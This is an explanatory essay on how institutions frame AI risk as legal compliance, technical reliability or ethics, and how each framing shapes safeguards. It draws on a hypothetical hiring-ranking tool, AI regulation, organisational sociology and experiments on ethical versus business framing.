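# Treating AI risk as legal compliance, technical reliability or ethics

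## Three ways an institution can treat the same AI risk

Institutions that use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what kind of problem its risks are. Many treat them as a legal matter, because the institution might break a rule and be penalised. Engineers are more likely to worry that the system will fail at its job. Other people object to some systems on moral grounds, and would still object if those systems were lawful and worked perfectly. These views tend to lead to different precautions. A lawyer reviewing software will often recommend records and notices, an engineer will want tests, and someone with a moral objection may want the project dropped.

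A *compliance framing* treats AI risk as the risk of breaking a law, rule or contract. A *reliability framing* treats it as the risk that a system will not meet its specification. An *ethical framing* treats it as a question of what people ought to do, including whether a system should exist. In all three framings, a *safeguard* is a test, document, limit, power or procedure meant to prevent or repair harm.

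### What a frame is

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the word "frame" its modern sense in *Frame Analysis* (1974). He wanted to know how people work out what is going on in front of them, and used "frame" for the basic elements of that understanding. *Framing Social Interaction*, a book on Goffman's method, finds the same approach in his earlier studies of stigma, games and behaviour in public places. In Goffman's view, people mostly pick up a frame without noticing.

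The political scientist Robert Entman later proposed a definition that is easier to apply to documents. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy, and sometimes all four. Entman gives the example of American foreign news during the Cold War, which presented certain civil wars as problems, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

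A frame can matter as much for what it omits as for what it includes. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued in the press over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, while negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait hardly came up. People can disagree fiercely inside one frame, as when two lawyers dispute which legal risk class a system belongs to.

An institution's frame is the way it defines a problem, which determines what it counts as a cause, a solution and a success. Success is not on Entman's list, but it belongs in this definition because an institution, unlike a newspaper reader, eventually has to decide when a problem is resolved. Entman also warned that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence its readers, who bring their own habits of thought. A company policy full of moral language is therefore weak evidence of how the company's staff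 make decisions.

### One ranking tool, three framings

In a hypothetical case, a supermarket chain builds software that ranks job applications so that its recruiters can start at the top of the list. Shortly before launch, someone notices that applicants with long gaps in their work history end up near the bottom. Some of them were raising children during those gaps, while others were ill, looking after a parent or in prison.

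If the chain hands the matter to its legal department, the lawyers will ask which rules apply and whether the chain meets them. In the European Union, they would start with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which puts certain uses in a "high-risk" class with extra duties. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. According to the examples in the European Commission's *Employment*, a ranking tool is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Software that only schedules interviews is exempt.

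Treating the risk as legal compliance produces a file of documents. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16*, the provider must keep documentation and logs, put the system through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU rules) and register. Under *Article 43*, as adopted in 2024, makers of hiring tools do this assessment themselves, without a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to assess products). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* says the provider verifies its own quality management system, then checks its own technical documentation against the legal requirements.

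Whoever signs the declaration can hold up the launch from inside the chain by refusing. National market surveillance authorities, which are outside it, can order a correction, withdrawal or recall under *Article 79*, and *Article 83* lets them act on purely formal defects such as a missing declaration. The matter closes when the file is complete and reopens after a substantial modification of the software. As for the gaps, the lawyers need to know whether the ranking disadvantages a group that discrimination law protects. They have a clear reason to act if most of the people it pushes down are mothers, but may have none if most are people who spent years out of work.

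Engineers presented with the same discovery would ask whether the software does what its specification says, under the conditions it will meet. If it misreads parental leave as missing data, that is a defect they can fix. But if the specification was to find people who will stay in the job, and applicants with employment gaps really do leave sooner, the software is working correctly when it ranks them low, and a reliability framing gives the engineers no reason to change it.

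Their document is a test report. *Responsible AI Governance Shouldn’t Start — Much Less End — at Legal Compliance* (2025), an article from ZwillGen, a US law firm with an AI practice, details what one might contain. It recommends recording the data, the test methods, the results for different groups and the known limitations, and setting thresholds for how far performance may drift before somebody has to respond. Riskier systems also need a plan for rolling back to the previous version, or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. ZwillGen suggests comparing errors by language or type of device, as well as across the groups in discrimination law. Such a check could reveal that the chain's software garbles applications sent from phones, which a legal review might never look for.

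A test lead can stop the launch when results miss a threshold, provided management has granted that power. Under this framing, too, review has no end date, because a new model, data source or setting requires another review.

If the supermarket chain treats the risk as an ethical one, it asks whether it should hold a gap in someone's working life against them, even if the gap predicts something. It also asks whether software should rank people at all when they cannot explain themselves to it. These questions remain even if the lawyers and testers find no problems. It is much less obvious who should answer them. *Beyond Bias and Compliance* (2023), a paper that draws on Aristotle, places ethics in civil society and in deliberation about right and wrong, and criticises companies for reducing it to "what is permissible". In the chain, the people deliberating might be directors, an ethics board,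 staff representatives or some former applicants.

They produce a reasoned decision, which may be a decision not to build the system. Unless the chain has given a board a veto, only its executives can stop the launch. The matter closes when the chain can defend its choice to the people who bear the consequences, and any of them may reopen it with a better objection. This is a weakness, because a moral discussion can go on until the launch date passes, whereas a deadline or a failed test forces a decision. The case shows only that the three lines of reasoning can diverge, and real companies may mix them from the start.

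### "Why do I need to do anything about it?"

Lawyers report meeting the compliance framing in an unusually pure form. In the ZwillGen article, Leong and Kumarasamy describe clients who ask why they need to do anything about a system that is not "high risk" under the EU's AI Act or Colorado's AI law. They write that these clients assume risk is whatever statutes define it to be. On that assumption, the legal category alone determines what counts as a problem, so a system outside it needs no remedy.

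Leong and Kumarasamy respond by pointing to systems that may fall outside the category and still do damage, such as coaching tools that shape how managers see an employee, or customer-service scores that affect pay. Their reasons for concern are mostly commercial: bad decisions, lost trust, embarrassing screenshots, and lawsuits under older laws. They are moving their clients from treating AI risk as compliance towards treating it as reliability, with reputation as the motive. They treat ethics largely as a question of what employees and customers will see as unfair.

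Ropes & Gray, a second law firm, reports a similar question in *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted*. Its clients commonly ask whether their personnel tools, such as software that transcribes interviews, are high-risk. The firm generally answers no, and advises clients to keep it that way by writing policies against using the tools to score people, watching for functions that creep towards evaluation, and keeping records of the intended use. Even if the aim is only to avoid the high-risk label, a company that follows this advice accepts a meaningful limit, because its software does not score anybody. Both firms sell advice on the subject and neither gives numbers, so their accounts show that clients ask the question, but not how often or what the clients did next.

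Letting statutes define the risk is a problem because statutes change. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before the law took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new version drops the "high risk" scope and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. From January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), organisations that use automated decision-making software in decisions about jobs, housing or credit must tell people they are using it, explain an adverse decision within 30 days and offer a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give violators 60 days to fix a violation before suing. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the postponement of Europe's high-risk duties for hiring tools, which will now apply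 only from 2 December 2027. If the supermarket chain operated in both places, it would have had to change its compliance file twice in a year, even though the software and the applicants were the same.

European legislators recognised that an AI system can pose a risk without breaking the law. Article 82 of the AI Act requires authorities to demand corrective measures when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

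### Frames and instruments

People can use laws, tests and codes of ethics within any of the three framings, although it is easy to associate laws only with compliance, tests only with reliability and codes only with ethics.

The EU's July 2026 amendment of the AI Act makes a moral judgement legally binding. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bases the ban on human dignity, personal autonomy and the rights of the child. Improving image quality would not address these concerns. A general image generator falls under the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate technical measures to prevent it, such as content filters or training the model to refuse. Technical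 evidence therefore decides whether a particular product may stay on the market.

The reverse also happens. If the supermarket chain adopts a code of ethics and has a project manager tick a box marked "fairness considered", it is treating the code as compliance. The word "ethics" doesn't reliably show how a company treats a risk. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* separates four meanings of the word: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. In the worst cases, scholars speak of "symbolic compliance", meaning outward signs of obeying a law without a change in conduct, or "ethics washing", meaning moral language that serves to avoid binding rules or costly changes. Finding out what could have stopped the project is a better way to identify the framing than reading the document's title. If only a lawyer's "no" could have stopped it, the framing was compliance.

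Institutions can also combine these framings or use them in turn. *Stronger Together* (2023), a paper on how ethical charters, legal tools and technical documentation fit together, criticises policymakers for using ethical principles to repair technology that already causes problems, when the principles work better as prevention. This suggests starting with ethics. The chain would do well to ask whether to rank people by work history before it pays for the software, because afterwards it will have to weigh the ethical question against money already spent.

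Another way to combine them is to put a price on each. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models a firm's choice between people and AI, and adds reliability, compliance and reputational risk to the effective cost of the AI, so a manager can compare unlike risks on one scale. The model has no separate cost for moral wrongness, so a moral objection would count only once it threatened the firm's reputation or became a legal duty.

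### Why compare hiring, medicine and weapons

Legal compliance is prominent in discussions of hiring software, technical reliability in those of medical devices, and ethics in those of autonomous weapons. Lawmakers have written rules about bias in hiring tools, and auditors have checked whether employers follow them. Regulators of medical devices want evidence that a product is safe and performs as its maker intends. Diplomats have debated whether autonomous weapons should select human targets at all. If framing shapes safeguards, the three fields should differ in their safeguards and in the risks those safeguards miss.

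How an institution frames an AI risk probably affects how it handles that risk, but enforcement also varies. The AI Act has the maker of a hiring tool assess its own compliance, but under the act's *Article 43*, AI in products already covered by EU safety law goes through that law's procedures, which can involve a notified body. These products include medical devices, and *Using artificial intelligence in medical devices*, from Finland's medicines agency, Fimea, lists testing and conformity assessment before sale among the provider's duties. So if medical AI undergoes more outside testing than hiring software, the reason may be the reliability framing, or it may be that someone with legal power requires the testing.

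The interests involved also differ. Employers buy hiring software to save time, and the applicants have no say in the purchase. States both acquire weapons and negotiate the rules for them. Harm is also easier to detect in some settings than in others. An injured patient has a doctor and a medical record, but a rejected applicant rarely learns where the software ranked her, and in a war the army that fired the weapon may control most of the evidence.

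Interests may even determine the frame. Entman called the frame of a news text an "imprint of power", a trace of whoever won the contest to define the issue. Suppose an industry lobbies to have its products treated as a paperwork problem, and the safeguards turn out weak. The lobbying would have produced both the framing and the weak safeguards.

Comparisons that keep the setting the same and change only the framing would be far more convincing. Colorado comes close because it passed two laws on the same kind of software within two years. But its legislature changed the duties along with the definition of the problem, so any difference in what employers do could come from either change.

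## Theories of how a frame shapes safeguards

Most theories that connect a frame with particular safeguards predate the current worry about AI. Scholars developed them to explain why American employers with long anti-discrimination policies went on discriminating, or why experienced engineers accepted a damaged seal on the space shuttle. To be useful, such a theory has to explain, step by step, how people's definition of a problem leads to what they do about it, so that critics can't simply attribute any result they dislike to framing.

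### Compliance and the paper trail

In 1994 the business scholar Lynn Sharp Paine contrasted two kinds of corporate ethics programme in the *Harvard Business Review*. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines had offered lower fines to convicted companies that already had a programme for preventing crime, and many companies asked their lawyers to build one. Paine called the usual result a compliance strategy. It aims to prevent unlawful conduct, assumes that people act mainly out of self-interest, and relies on rules, monitoring and punishment. The second kind, an integrity strategy, aims at responsible conduct more broadly. Managers lead it, and it extends to how the company sets targets, pays people and makes decisions.

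One of Paine's examples is the retailer Sears. In 1992 customers and officials in more than forty states accused its car repair shops of selling people work they did not need. Paine found no sign that head office had set out to defraud anyone, but Sears had given its mechanics and sales staff quotas and commissions. A code of conduct would have prohibited cheating without changing the quotas.

Surveys of employees mostly support Paine's view. Trevino et al. (1999), in *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, surveyed staff at six large American companies and found that an approach based on values worked best. *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* (1999), a study of a large financial services company, linked seven outcomes in employees' attitudes and behaviour to a belief that the ethics programme affirmed values, but only four to a belief that it was about compliance. Willingness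 to report misconduct depended on the combination of the two beliefs, so the study does not support dropping the rules. Good treatment of staff could also explain the results of both surveys, since it may improve both employees' conduct and their opinion of the ethics programme.

*The Criminalization of Compliance*, an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, claims that some compliance programmes cause misconduct. People who break the law at work usually need a way to keep seeing themselves as good people. The article argues that when a company copies the methods of criminal law, staff see its programme as less legitimate and find it easier to excuse their own misconduct.

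The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that companies help decide what the law means, which Paine had more or less taken as given. Waldman (2020) sets out her account in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, starting with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work without defining it. Personnel managers and lawyers therefore have to tell their employer what the ban requires, and they tend to describe the task as avoiding lawsuits. They write policies, open diversity offices and set up complaint procedures, which other firms copy. An employee with a grievance then takes it to the diversity office before going to court, and if she does sue, the company's lawyers cite the same procedure in its defence. Eventually judges treat the procedure's existence as evidence that the company did not discriminate.

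Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the people a law regulates end up deciding what it means. The process also explains why symbolic compliance benefits companies, which can win a case with a policy that nobody in the company enforces.

The last step of this theory has unusually good evidence behind it. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in job discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of such procedures. In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) then examined which side won. They counted a judge as deferring only if the judge ignored the question of whether a procedure was adequate, addressed it only superficially, or relied on the procedure despite admitting its faults.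 *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) shows how far such deference can go. The company's harassment policy told the employee to report her supervisor's harassment to the supervisor, and gave no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged both points but ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

Each procedure that a judge accepted without examining it was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The drop was nearly as large when a judge deferred to a procedure as when a judge examined it and found it adequate. Judges deferred to almost twice as many procedures as they examined and approved. By 1999, deference appeared in over 35 per cent of district court opinions.

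A judge who has already decided for the employer might cite the policy afterwards to justify the result. Krieger and colleagues admit that they cannot tell from written opinions whether this happened. But the link held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favour employees more. Simple political bias is therefore an unlikely explanation. Because the study starts with existing procedures, it cannot show that a compliance framing inside companies produced them.

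Waldman is the better source for the framing step because he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products. European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, in order to protect the people the data describe. Waldman found trade associations, handbooks and law firms explaining duties like this one as ways to reduce the company's own risk. In one series of webinars, experts described managing risk to the company as the "heart" of data protection. A privacy impact assessment should identify threats to individuals, but a company that thinks this way will see it mainly as a record to show an investigator.

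Vague law leaves room for such readings. The same European law requires "unambiguous" consent to the use of ordinary data and "explicit" consent for sensitive data, but Waldman could find no official text explaining what makes unambiguous consent explicit. Regulators seldom correct a convenient reading, at least in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission was averaging about ten privacy cases a year.

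In a post on TeachPrivacy, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove agrees that privacy law has significant shortcomings but thinks many of its provisions, and many company programmes, are generally good. Waldman's interviews show professionals reading the law narrowly, but they can't resolve that disagreement because they don't show how much data the same companies would have collected without the law.

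Michael Power, a professor of accounting, traced the problem to checking itself. Auditors cannot watch everything an organisation does, so they inspect its system of controls instead, and organisations respond by building systems that are easy to inspect. Organisations then shift their effort towards whatever leaves a record. At the supermarket chain in the earlier example, an auditor could confirm in an afternoon that somebody had signed a bias assessment. Finding out whether the ranking was fair to a person who had spent four years nursing a parent would take far longer, and the auditor would first have to decide what fairness means.

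Even Maltby acknowledges the extraordinary success of Power's phrase "the audit society" at the start of *There is no such thing as audit society*. That popularity is a reason for some caution, since almost any form-filling can be used to illustrate the phrase. Power was more careful than many who borrowed it. He wrote in The Independent that organisations need audits, often very demanding ones, because fraud and waste flourish without strict outside oversight. But he complained that a narrow idea of audit had displaced other kinds of accountability. Power (2022) later asked, in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, how digitisation and corporate surveillance should change the argument. Digitisation could weaken it, because if hiring software logs every ranking, an auditor can examine the rankings themselves and rely less on the paperwork about them.

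These critics mostly describe companies that face a law and respond badly. The best reply in defense of compliance is that other companies would do nothing without a law. An integrity strategy depends on managers who want integrity, and it does not protect a job applicant whose prospective employer has no such managers. A binding rule sets a minimum standard for unwilling companies and lets outsiders enforce it. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), an employer denied a woman a promotion, saying that its policy against nepotism ruled her out. The court decided in her favor because the company had often ignored the policy for men whose wives worked there, and her promotion would not have violated it anyway.

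The floor argument is much stronger for rules that require a result than for rules that only require a procedure. Krieger and colleagues point to earlier research in which agreements that held companies accountable for goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. The argument also assumes that outsiders can see who has fallen below the floor. They can't do so in cases of null compliance, where nobody outside can tell whether a missing disclosure breaks the law.

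### Principles without enforcement

Companies and governments have also tried to deal with AI risk by stating ethical principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 such initiatives and noted that they had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. He doubted that principles would work as well in AI as they do in medicine. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that can punish them. AI developers have little of this. Their main duty is to their employer, and no professional body can bar them from practising.

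Mittelstadt also suspected that agreement on principles hides disagreement about politics and values. Everyone in the supermarket chain can sign a statement in favour of fairness, even if one manager thinks it fair to reject applicants who are likely to leave and another thinks it cruel. Signing it doesn't commit either manager to any particular treatment of employment gaps.

Principles can, however, become law, as human dignity did in the EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images. This example answers the charge that principles are useless. It does not answer Mittelstadt's narrower claim, because the ban binds companies as a law with penalties rather than as a principle.

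In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner argued that technology companies were offering ethics as a substitute for rules. If legislators believe an industry is already dealing with a problem, they have less reason to act. Companies can also choose the principles that restrict them least, which Wagner called "ethics shopping". He proposed conditions for taking companies' ethical commitments seriously, including outside participation, independent oversight, and a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law. Without such conditions, a company risks little. Google, for example, announced an advisory council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it in April, after protests about its members.

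Ethics washing is difficult to prove because it depends on why a company made a commitment, and even a sincere commitment can fail for reasons such as a budget cut. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies misuse the word "ethics" but objects to the common reaction of treating moral philosophy as the same thing as corporate ethics boards and self-regulation schemes. She calls this reaction "ethics bashing". For Bietti, ethics is a way of asking which policies are better and why. If an ethics board has no power, that is a reason to give it power or to pass a law, and choosing between the two takes moral argument. Accusing a company of ethics washing also assumes that the company ought to be doing something else.

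Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that people can blame AI to avoid their own responsibility for the values these systems embody. Both philosophers explain persuasively why institutions need moral reasoning, but their arguments don't give the person doing that reasoning any means of stopping a launch.

### What happened to research ethics boards

Ethical demands have had binding force in US medical research for about fifty years. From 1932, the US Public Health Service followed some 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis, and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. The press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later, Congress passed the National Research Act, which made ethics review a condition of federal funding and set up a commission to state the underlying principles. The commission's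 *Belmont Report* (1979) named respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice.

The resulting boards have real authority. Under the federal rules, a board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It reviews a study before it starts and can refuse permission, and university officials may not overrule a refusal. Few corporate AI ethics bodies have had comparable authority.

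The paperwork grew later, around 2000, when federal officials suspended research at several leading universities, including Duke in 1999 and Johns Hopkins in 2001, where a healthy volunteer had died in an asthma study. Universities that feared losing their funding hired compliance staff and documented everything. Power's mechanism fits this history well, because an inspector can check minutes and signed forms in a day but can't easily check whether a patient understood what she was agreeing to.

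Green and colleagues (2006) measured some of the burden of review by submitting one observational study to 43 clinics for military veterans. One site exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 demanded a full review and one rejected it as too risky. The study was the same everywhere, so these differences came from the review boards. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time.

The veto and the duty to obtain consent both survived, so the ethical demand had not simply decayed into paperwork. Researchers who expect a review presumably drop some bad ideas before proposing them, though nobody can count the studies that were never proposed. Regulators have also trimmed the process. Revised rules, which took general effect in 2019, ended yearly re-review for many low-risk studies and required researchers to begin consent forms with a short summary of the most important information.

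A more serious limit is that, under American rules, the boards should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board can therefore protect the people whose data train an AI system, but not the people on whom it is later used. In 2021 a group at Stanford described a separate review to fill this gap, which required some AI researchers to address risks to society before they could receive a grant.

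The history does not separate the effect of framing from the effect of the threat to federal funding, which came with the demand for documentation. Universities afraid of losing that funding might have produced the same paperwork whatever they believed the boards were for.

### Systems that do not work, and tests that miss the point

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that critics and regulators often assume an AI system does what its seller claims, and so debate ethical issues such as bias or consent without first asking for proof that it works. The paper catalogues the ways systems fail, including attempts at impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face, as well as bad engineering and inflated marketing.

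Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accused more than 20,000 unemployed people. The state later found that about 93 per cent of the fraud findings made without human involvement were mistaken. Objecting to these errors didn't require a theory of justice, and a basic check of a sample of cases would have prevented most of the harm.

An objection based on a system's failures no longer applies if the maker fixes them. A campaigner who opposes face recognition because it misidentifies people has no argument left once it identifies them correctly, and may then face a more powerful tool. AI has also improved enormously since 2022, so it is less safe than it was to assume that a system will perform poorly. It is still reasonable to demand proof that any particular product works.

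Testing for fairness has its own problem, which Andrew Selbst and colleagues explained in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Engineers manage complexity by treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs, and they measure fairness inside the box. But an applicant's treatment depends on much that lies outside it. The supermarket chain could adjust its software until it ranked parents and non-parents equally, and its recruiters might still skip anyone with an employment gap. The hiring would then be unfair even though the test was accurate. Selbst and colleagues called this the "framing trap". They also warned of a "solutionism trap", in which engineers improve a technology without considering whether the job needs technology at all.

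An engineer could fairly answer that the chain can broaden its test by testing the software and the recruiters together and counting who gets hired. Outsiders can also put a crude number in a rule and check it, which they can't do with a rich account of social context. The solutionism trap is harder to escape through broader testing, because no test of a ranking tool can show that ranking people is acceptable.

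Even a sensible test can become less effective over time. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept a flawed joint in the shuttle's booster rockets. Under the original design, hot gas was never supposed to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joint, but in 1981 engineers found that it had eroded one. They analysed the damage, concluded that the seal had a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Later erosion looked normal to them, and when worse damage appeared, they analysed and accepted that too. On 28 January 1986, after a very cold night, a joint failed and seven astronauts died.

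Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, people largely followed NASA's procedures, and those procedures made each step look reasonable. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked lives. An AI company could repeat the pattern by setting a limit on how far a model's performance may drift and then raising the limit whenever the model exceeds it without an accident.

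This theory has trouble explaining the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them after pressure from NASA, which looks more like a conflict over power and schedules than a shared failure to see the danger. Vaughan answered that the engineers could not prove their case by the standards everyone in the meeting accepted, and that NASA had come to expect proof of danger when it should have expected proof of safety. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 strengthened the theory, because foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights and NASA had grown used to it. But both cases are famous because they ended in disaster. Engineers accept small deviations all the time, often correctly, and no one has counted those cases.

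### Rigid framing

*Ethical Blindness* (Palazzo, Krings and Hoffrage, 2011) offers a theory that covers every frame, including the ethical one. It starts from the idea that people can use only one frame at a time, just as a viewer of a well-known optical illusion sees either a vase or two faces. This is harmless if people switch between frames. Under pressure from a boss, a deadline or a professional culture, some stop switching, which Palazzo and colleagues call rigid framing. For example, someone stuck in a legal frame assumes that the law is the only moral limit on profit, while someone stuck in a scientific frame assumes that experts should prevail over the worries of the laypeople affected. In time, such a person may become unable to see the ethical side of a decision, even though it violates values she holds and would apply elsewhere.

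Their examples include Dennis Gioia, who worked on recalls at Ford when its Pinto cars were catching fire in rear collisions and later wondered why he had not seen how serious the problem was. They suggest looking at a decision through several frames in turn and then combining the results. They add that people can be just as rigid about ethics, and cite research on the outrage of religious fundamentalists towards those who violate sacred values. In AI, a board that is outraged by any use of face recognition might never ask whether a particular use would find missing children.

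The evidence for blindness comes largely from people's later accounts of what they did, and people who have done something terrible have a motive to say they did not notice. Laboratory tests of framing avoid this problem because they record decisions as people make them.

A competing explanation is that people see the moral problem but lack the power to act on it. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who work on AI ethics at technology companies. These employees had little authority over products, so they presented their concerns to product teams as matters of regulation or product quality. That often worked, but product teams tended not to act on concerns that fitted neither description. If this is typical, a company's compliance framing may depend more on who has to be persuaded than on what staff are able to see, and teaching them to switch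 frames would achieve little.

### Predictions

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Paine | Rules and training change little while pay and targets still reward the harm | Conduct improves although pay and targets stay the same |
| Edelman, Waldman | Vague or procedural duties produce policies and records, with little benefit to the people the law protects | Those people gain as much from procedural duties as from duties to reach a result |
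| Power | Effort moves to whatever auditors check, and other harms persist | Harms outside the audit fall as well |
| Binding rules as a floor | Reluctant companies improve once outsiders can enforce a rule | Reluctant companies behave the same with or without enforcement |
| Mittelstadt | Principles without sanctions give way when they become expensive | Companies regularly give up profitable products on principle alone |
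| Wagner | Ethics initiatives multiply when new laws threaten and fade when the threat passes | Their number and budgets do not follow the threat of legislation |
| Raji and colleagues | Independent tests find that many disputed systems fail at their basic task | Most disputed systems pass |
| Selbst and colleagues | Software that passes a fairness test still leads to unfair decisions in use | Test results reliably match the decisions people make with the software |
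| Vaughan | Safety limits loosen after each breach that causes no accident | Limits stay put after harmless breaches |
| Palazzo and colleagues | People who consider a second frame notice harms they had missed | They had noticed the harms already, or still miss them |

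## Experiments on framing and behaviour

Researchers can give randomly chosen groups of people different versions of the same decision. If the groups then behave differently, what the researchers changed is the likely cause. But the decisions are usually small or imaginary. Most of these experiments also compare people who see a decision as business with people who see it as ethics. Seeing a decision as business is not the same as seeing it as legal compliance, so researchers have largely not tested the effect of seeing it as compliance.

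### Weak sanctions

*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) tested whether the threat of a fine makes people keep an agreement. Participants imagined they had made a costly agreement to reduce pollution and decided whether to cheat. Only some of them faced inspections and fines. The chance of detection was 5 per cent under a weak system and 50 per cent under a strong one, according to *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping*, a later paper by Chui and Grieder that built on this work.

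In two studies, participants cooperated less under a weak sanctioning system than under no system. Even a small chance of a fine makes cheating slightly less profitable, so anyone who only compared costs and benefits should have cheated less under the weak system. In one of the studies, sanctions also led more participants to see the decision as a business one and fewer to see it as an ethical one.

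Tenbrunsel and Messick explained this in two steps, which they called signalling and processing. A sanction signals which frame applies, because a fine suggests that the question is whether cheating is profitable. The frame then affects how people process the decision. Those who see the decision as a business one weigh the profit from cheating against the likely fine, while those who see it as an ethical one think cheating is wrong and give little weight to the size of the fine.

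An example with invented numbers shows how a weak fine can backfire even though it deters some people. Suppose 100 managers face the pollution decision:

| | No fine | Weak fine | Strong fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| See an ethical decision | 60, of whom 6 cheat | 20, of whom 2 cheat | 20, of whom 2 cheat |
| See a business decision | 40, of whom 32 cheat | 80, of whom 60 cheat | 80, of whom 16 cheat |
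| Total who cheat | 38 | 62 | 18 |

Among managers who see the choice as a business decision, the weak fine cuts cheating from 80 to 75 per cent and the strong fine cuts it to 20 per cent. But either fine also moves 40 managers out of the ethical group, where only one in ten cheats. The weak fine therefore leads many more managers to cheat than it deters.

A third study supported the processing step. According to a review that Messick co-wrote in the National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), strong sanctions reduced cheating only among people who saw the decision as a business one. The signalling step is less well supported, because Tenbrunsel and Messick changed the sanction and let participants frame the decision themselves. A participant who had already decided to cheat may have called it a business decision because that sounded better.

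Fines may also make people trust each other less. The threat of a fine suggests that other people are cheating, and few people want to pay for cleaner air when others don't. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* (Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer, 2006) reported a series of studies in which this loss of trust could reduce cooperation generally. The effect depended on how much people had trusted the group and the authority beforehand. This explanation doesn't require a change of frame, and it suggests a different remedy. A regulator could rebuild trust by publishing figures showing that most firms comply, but the figures might have little effect on a manager who has stopped seeing pollution as a moral matter.

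In *Ethical Breakdowns*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011) use the idea of a shift from ethics to business to explain Ford's launch of the Pinto. Ford put dollar amounts on a redesign, lawsuits and lives, and concluded that paying off lawsuits would be cheaper than the repair. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that few of the executives thought they were doing wrong, because they saw only a business decision. But the article quotes a Ford official as saying that anyone who told Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president, about the flaw would have lost their job, which suggests that some employees kept quiet out of fear.

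### Changing only the label

A cleaner test keeps the financial incentives the same and changes only how people think about the decision. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021), in *It's Just Business*, put participants in either a business frame or an ethical one, and found that those in the business frame misrepresented the facts more.

Rees and colleagues traced the difference to three thought processes. People in a business frame did more cost–benefit analysis, showed less concern for others and thought in more concrete terms. In a pretest with 100 people recruited online, two coders rated participants' written answers for each process from 1 to 7. All three differences appeared, and each was about one standard deviation, which is large. However, the pretest is partly circular, because people who have just adopted a business frame will naturally write about costs.

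Further studies altered the thought processes directly and could either reduce or increase misrepresentation. This suggests that a sales team could keep seeing its work as business and still become more honest, for instance by thinking harder about its customers. Rees and colleagues also report that they had expected a business frame to make people focus more on themselves, but dropped this hypothesis after their early studies did not support it.

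Other researchers have found similar effects in games. Batson and Moran (1999), described in the National Academies review, used a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players cooperated more when the game was called a "Social Exchange Study" than when it was called a "Business Transaction Study". Elliot and colleagues (1998) had participants read news briefs about business strategy and later play a game about contributing to a common good. Those who had read about entrepreneurial strategies cooperated in about 39 per cent of rounds, compared with 75 per cent for those who had read about cooperative ones. Both groups had read about business, so different accounts of business can evidently have different framing effects.

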